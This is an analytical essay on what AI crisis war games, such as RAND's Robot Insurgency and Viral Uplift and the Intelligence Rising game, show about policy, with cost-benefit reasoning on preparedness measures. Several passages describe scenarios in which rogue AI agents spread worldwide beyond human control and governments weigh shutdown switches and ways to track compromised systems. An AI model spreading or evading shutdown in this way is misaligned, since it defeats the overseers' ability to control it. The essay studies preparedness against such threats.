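The evidence doesn't support "likely," because the designers wrote the attack into the scenario. "Could not stop them" presents the players' opinion as fact and omits their reason, which was how far the agents had already spread. "War games" suggests that the players' decisions changed what the agents did. The evidence supports this version: "In four RAND exercises in 2025, players learned that rogue AI agents had already spread worldwide, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible."

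If the writer also wants a probability, she can add: "In a separate survey in 2026, the median AI expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, including through accidents and human misuse." She should not join the two sentences with "so". If her editor has room only for a headline, "Players in rogue-AI exercise doubt Washington could respond effectively" is still accurate.

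## What games show about policy options, and when possibility is reason enough to prepare

People can use games to find out what a government might do in an AI crisis without taking a view on how likely one is. One player is enough to show that an option exists. For example, someone playing the energy secretary might propose running water plants by hand until the rogue agents are gone. Her proposal adds an option to the list, but it doesn't show that enough staff still know how to work the pumps, that manual operation would keep the agents out, or that a president would order it.

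Showing that an option is missing is harder. Smith and colleagues write that players in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and thought the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out. A dozen players can establish that none of them knew of such a plan, but not that none exists, since it might be classified or belong to an agency that sent nobody. Their not knowing of one would be strong evidence in the fourth group, who were all current or former officials, and much weaker evidence in the third, who were nearly all analysts. Even so, a plan that the President's advisers have never heard of would be of little use in a crisis, and anyone with the right clearance could find out whether one exists by asking the agencies.

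### What the players of Robot Insurgency asked for

RAND's report lists seven capabilities and five playbooks. Players explicitly asked for some of them, and notetakers recorded others that the discussion implied would be useful. For example, players were unsure which robots and control systems were most at risk. In the report, Smith and colleagues reasonably infer from this that the government needs to know which systems companies have deployed, and that the systems may need shutdown switches and manual backups.

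Players in all four runs suggested spending more on quickly identifying who is behind an AI-enabled attack. They had good reason to, since their best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI conflicted. But the games didn't test what players would do with a fast answer. Suppose a new team of analysts could name a culprit within a day but was wrong one time in five. A committee that trusted the team might mobilize against China over an attack China had nothing to do with, whereas one still in doubt might have waited. Rerunning the scenario with rapid attribution, as RAND suggests, would show whether players use such a tool well, but not whether anyone can build one.

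Players had more doubts about the request for a targeted shutdown. In two runs, players who worked backwards from the crisis raised concerns that putting shutdown switches in many networked products could harm security and civil rights. Players were also unsure how a shutdown would work on machines that the agents had already compromised, and asked for more detail on the social and economic side effects of emergency measures. In every run, at least some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly during the attack, which might require some of the same data centres that others wanted to isolate.

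Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Both wanted a messaging plan, but neither agreed on the message. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis.

For each of the three requests, a practical test would look quite different from another session of the game:

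| Request | What players did | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid attribution | Favoured different responses to different culprits | Analysts try to trace staged attacks without knowing who staged them |
| Targeted shutdown | Wanted it in all four runs, and doubted it was feasible on a wide scale | Companies switch off a sample of real machines at the government's request |
| A plan written beforehand | Said the country lacked one, and disagreed about parts of it | Agencies follow a draft plan in an unannounced drill |

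These tests could show that a measure is feasible, and partly whether it would work, but not whether a president would use it.

### Viral Uplift and the European exercises

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises had more players but the same limit. Shenk and colleagues report on ten sessions in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning first. With that many players, we can be fairly confident, but only that similar people would want the same thing after the same briefing.

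But the briefing was about a virus that had already escaped, and people who have just heard about one will wish that somebody had noticed sooner. If the story had begun with a suspicious order to a company that makes DNA, they might have ranked screening such orders first. A health ministry also can't learn from the ranking how many days of warning a better system would give, though epidemiologists could estimate that from past outbreaks.

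Other recommendations depended on questions about the technology. Players had to judge whether AI merely helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the threat completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Watching a small number of laboratories could be enough if AI mostly speeds up the work of trained biologists, but restricting the models makes more sense if AI lets amateurs do the same work. Researchers could test this by comparing how well people perform laboratory tasks with and without AI, while players in an exercise can only give their opinions.

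*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which dealt with misuse rather than loss of control. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and publicly backed the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional AI model. Criminals were using the model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appeared with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. The government could still put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helped much.

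Several of the findings are about what the officials wanted, such as an independent ability to evaluate AI models, but one is about what they did. Without an agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is better evidence than a request, because they actually lost the time. But there was no comparison group with a threshold, and officials who had one might have spent just as long arguing about whether the attacks had crossed it.

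Shamir and colleagues also write that specific, practical information for the most exposed organizations "was found more useful than broad warnings or silence". The officials probably judged this from experience and may be right. But the exercise had no hospitals or power companies to receive the messages, so it could not show which message would have helped them most.

There is also evidence from outside the games that thresholds are missing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. Two of the researchers, van Soest and Zakaria, worked on both reports, so the agreement isn't fully independent. But readers can check the claim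 against the companies' current frameworks, which they can't do with a claim about how a meeting felt.

Somani and colleagues also recommend measures that Robot Insurgency does not list, including protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and better tracking of who has large amounts of computing power. This may be because the game's players first meet the agents during an attack, when a whistleblower can no longer prevent it, and have only two hours. An option that never comes up in a game may therefore still be good at a different time.

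### Pausing and coordination in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising seems to go further than these exercises, because its players choose policies and then see how the story ends. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the facilitators report that games frequently end better when players pause AI development before the most advanced systems, and that coordination between states often helps too. They conclude that good futures "almost always require coordination" between actors who have strong reasons to compete. This looks like evidence that the two policies work.

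But much of the benefit comes from the rules. Players can research safety technologies, and a pause gives them more time to do so before anyone rolls for safety. The game is therefore built on the assumption that safety research works if people have time for it. Coordination can also reduce the number of teams that deploy, and so the number of rolls that have to succeed. With the invented 70 percent chance of safety used earlier, a treaty that left one team deploying instead of three would cut the share of games that end badly from 66 to 30 percent without making any AI safer. If the treaty also allowed enough research to raise the chance of safety to 90 percent, 10 percent of games would end badly.

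The facilitators' rulings also matter. Facilitators differed slightly in how they decided how safe an advanced system was, and the game gave them no fixed formula for a pause that the players had invented. They write that military conflict never improved an ending and generally made safe deployment less likely, because it destroyed data centres and the world lost researchers and safety work. Those rulings are sensible, but they mean that any agreement that prevents a war will tend to improve the ending.

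The small number of teams gives treaties another advantage. A treaty between two governments and two companies covers every team in the usual game, while a real one would leave out other countries and many smaller companies. The facilitators acknowledge that startups appear only as shocks and play no part in the larger story. The game therefore provides little evidence against the objection that a pause would simply let outsiders catch up.

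Even with these rules, a comparison between games with and without a pause would be hard to interpret. Players who agree to a pause probably trust each other more than players who don't, and they might have avoided a war anyway. To separate some of these effects, facilitators could take the final positions of past games and work out the endings again as if safety research had no benefit. If games with a pause still ended better, something else would have to explain it, such as fewer deployments or fewer wars.

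The players' own behaviour is more informative. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat, and at least one usually cheated. This is a warning against plans that depend on promises alone, but it doesn't mean that most parties cheat. If each of four parties independently had a 25 percent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 68 percent of agreements. The secret question may also have given players the idea of cheating, although real governments are unlikely to need a prompt to consider it.

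The game shows that some players choose to pause and that agreements to pause are fragile. The claim that a pause makes AI safer is an assumption. The best arguments for or against a pause have to come from evidence about how fast safety research advances and how well inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Governments can't prepare for everything that might happen, so they need a way to weigh a measure against its cost. By the usual rule, a measure is worth buying if

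probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a team that traces AI-enabled attacks would cost $1 billion and remove 10 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. If the loss were certain to happen without the team, the team would be worth $100 billion. If the probability of the loss were 1 percent, the team would be worth $1 billion, so it is worth more than it costs only if the probability is above 1 percent. A game can show at most that the probability is above zero, and even that requires evidence that the events in the game could happen in the real world.

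The probability must cover the same period as the cost. If the team costs $1 billion every year, the loss has to be more than 1 percent likely each year, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade.

Games also don't show how much of the risk a measure would remove. If the team removed only 1 percent of the risk, the loss would have to be more than 10 percent likely to justify the team. An untested measure can therefore be a bad purchase even when the disaster is quite likely, though debates about whether to act on a game's results usually focus on the probability of the disaster.

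The required probability differs enormously between measures. These figures are invented, and all assume a possible loss of $1 trillion:

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written plan, with drills | $20 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| A team to trace attacks | $1 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Shutdown switches in every robot and vehicle | $60 billion | 20% | 30% |

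An official who thinks the probability is between 0.5 and 5 percent can buy the plan and reject the switches without a better estimate. She needs one only to decide on the team. For that decision, forecasters only have to say whether the loss is more or less likely than 1 percent, which is easier than answering "how likely is an AI catastrophe?"

A long list of measures is harder to justify than this table suggests, because the measures reduce some of the same risk. Suppose the government bought all twelve items on RAND's list from Robot Insurgency, each cost $1 billion, and each removed 10 percent of whatever risk the earlier ones had left. The first would be worth its cost if the probability was above 1 percent, but the twelfth would need a probability above about 3.2 percent because less risk would remain for it to remove. A finance ministry has reason to consider this overlap, even if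 players drawing up a list in two hours do not.

The rule can also be too strict. It treats a $1 trillion loss as a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion loss, but many people would consider it even worse. Families insure their houses even though insurers charge more than they pay out on average, because losing a house would ruin them. A government could likewise decide to pay for the team at a probability of 0.7 percent if the loss might cripple the country. The severity of the loss would be a reason to accept a lower probability, but not to ignore probability.

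### The case for planning from possibility

In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke contrasts asking how likely a disaster is with asking what would happen if it occurred, and calls the second approach possibilistic thinking. For a nuclear power station, the answer to the first question might be a very small number that reassures everyone. To answer the second, planners have to work out where the residents would go and who would drive the evacuation buses. Clarke wants planners to ask both questions. He worries that organizations use small probabilities as an excuse not to think about the consequences.

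AI crisis games suit this kind of thinking well. An official who believes that rogue agents are extremely unlikely can discover in Robot Insurgency, without changing her mind, that she doesn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Deciding the order may take only a few weeks of staff time.

The argument is strongest for measures that are useful in many crises. Better biological surveillance would help against natural epidemics as well as AI-designed ones, and backups for power and water would help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm. Suppose such a measure costs $1 billion but is worth $950 million for reasons unrelated to AI. Its effect on AI risk then has to be worth only the remaining $50 million. If the measure removes 10 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss from an AI crisis, it is worth funding when the probability of that loss is above 0.05 percent. If its other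 uses are worth more than $1 billion, it is worth funding even if the AI crisis is impossible.

People sometimes call such measures "no-regret", but the players in Robot Insurgency used the phrase more narrowly, for responses that make sense whoever carried out the attack, such as isolating a suspect data centre. If there is no attack, cutting off a data centre that hospitals rely on is a mistake. A budget official who sees "no-regret" in a summary of the game should therefore check whether the measure would still be worth buying in a year when nothing happens.

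Recent policy discussions use similar reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting, attended by two members of Congress, on how the US government could prepare for misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could pose significant risks even though its timing is uncertain. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a full-day exercise in 2025 with Canada's Privy Council Office, goes further and recommends that governments immediately "assess and address" the most challenging scenarios because they are increasingly plausible, could arrive soon, and would be very harmful.

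Plausibility and high stakes are good reasons to assess a scenario, since an assessment costs little and might show how likely the scenario is. They are weaker reasons to address it, because addressing it could mean anything from a telephone list to the $60 billion of switches. CIGI describes its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning, which fits assessment better.

A written plan can do harm. In his earlier book *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke studied official plans for disasters such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because they promised things that nobody knew how to do and served mainly to reassure people. A plan for shutting down every infected robot could become one. If ministers believed in it, they might allow companies to deploy more robots than they otherwise would. The drills, which would test the plan,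 are therefore the part of the invented budget most worth paying for.

### Fear, and possibilities that conflict

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the main reason for distrusting this approach in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome arouses strong emotion, he argues, people concentrate on how bad it is and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss:

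| Possible loss | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People who faced losing money paid 18 times as much to avoid it when the loss became almost certain, while those who faced an electric shock paid less than one and a half times as much. If ministers react to a rogue AI as these people reacted to the shock, they will approve almost the same budget whether the probability is 1 percent or 99 percent. A vivid game could make them even less sensitive to the probability.

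A defender of games can reply that ministers have advisers and budget limits, which the people in the experiment did not. She could add that indifference to probability can also make people do too little. People in the experiment paid surprisingly little to avoid a near-certain shock, and governments sometimes do little about dangers that experts consider quite likely. But this reply is a reason to state a probability alongside the story, which is what Sunstein wants.

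His other objection is harder to answer. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance, because acting and failing to act can both lead to disaster. Shutdown switches might stop a rogue AI, but a hostile government might also learn to operate them and turn off every ambulance in the country. Suppose the switches would cut a 2 percent risk of losing $1 trillion by a fifth, an expected benefit of $4 billion. If they also created a 1 percent risk of a $500 billion sabotage attack, the expected harm would be $5 billion, even before counting the cost of the switches. If the risk of sabotage was only 0.1 percent, the expected harm would be $500 million. Both dangers are possible in either case, so the official needs their probabilities to judge whether the switches make the country safer.

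Players in Robot Insurgency also faced possibilities that called for opposite actions, and they looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. In all four runs, they said it would be useful to set up a back channel with China about rogue AI before any crisis. The channel would take little to set up and could help each government persuade the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

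Looking for measures of this kind is probably the best reply to Sunstein, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Many disasters are possible, and a $20 million plan for each of a thousand would cost $20 billion. Ministers also have limited time, and preparing for rogue AI leaves them less of it for floods. To decide which plans to write first, they need at least a rough idea of which disasters are more likely.

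Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He accepts that guarding against the worst outcome can then be reasonable, provided that governments consider the precautions' costs and the new dangers they create. He and Clarke might therefore both support a back channel with China. They would be more likely to disagree about spending $60 billion on shutdown switches, and running Robot Insurgency again would do little to settle that disagreement.
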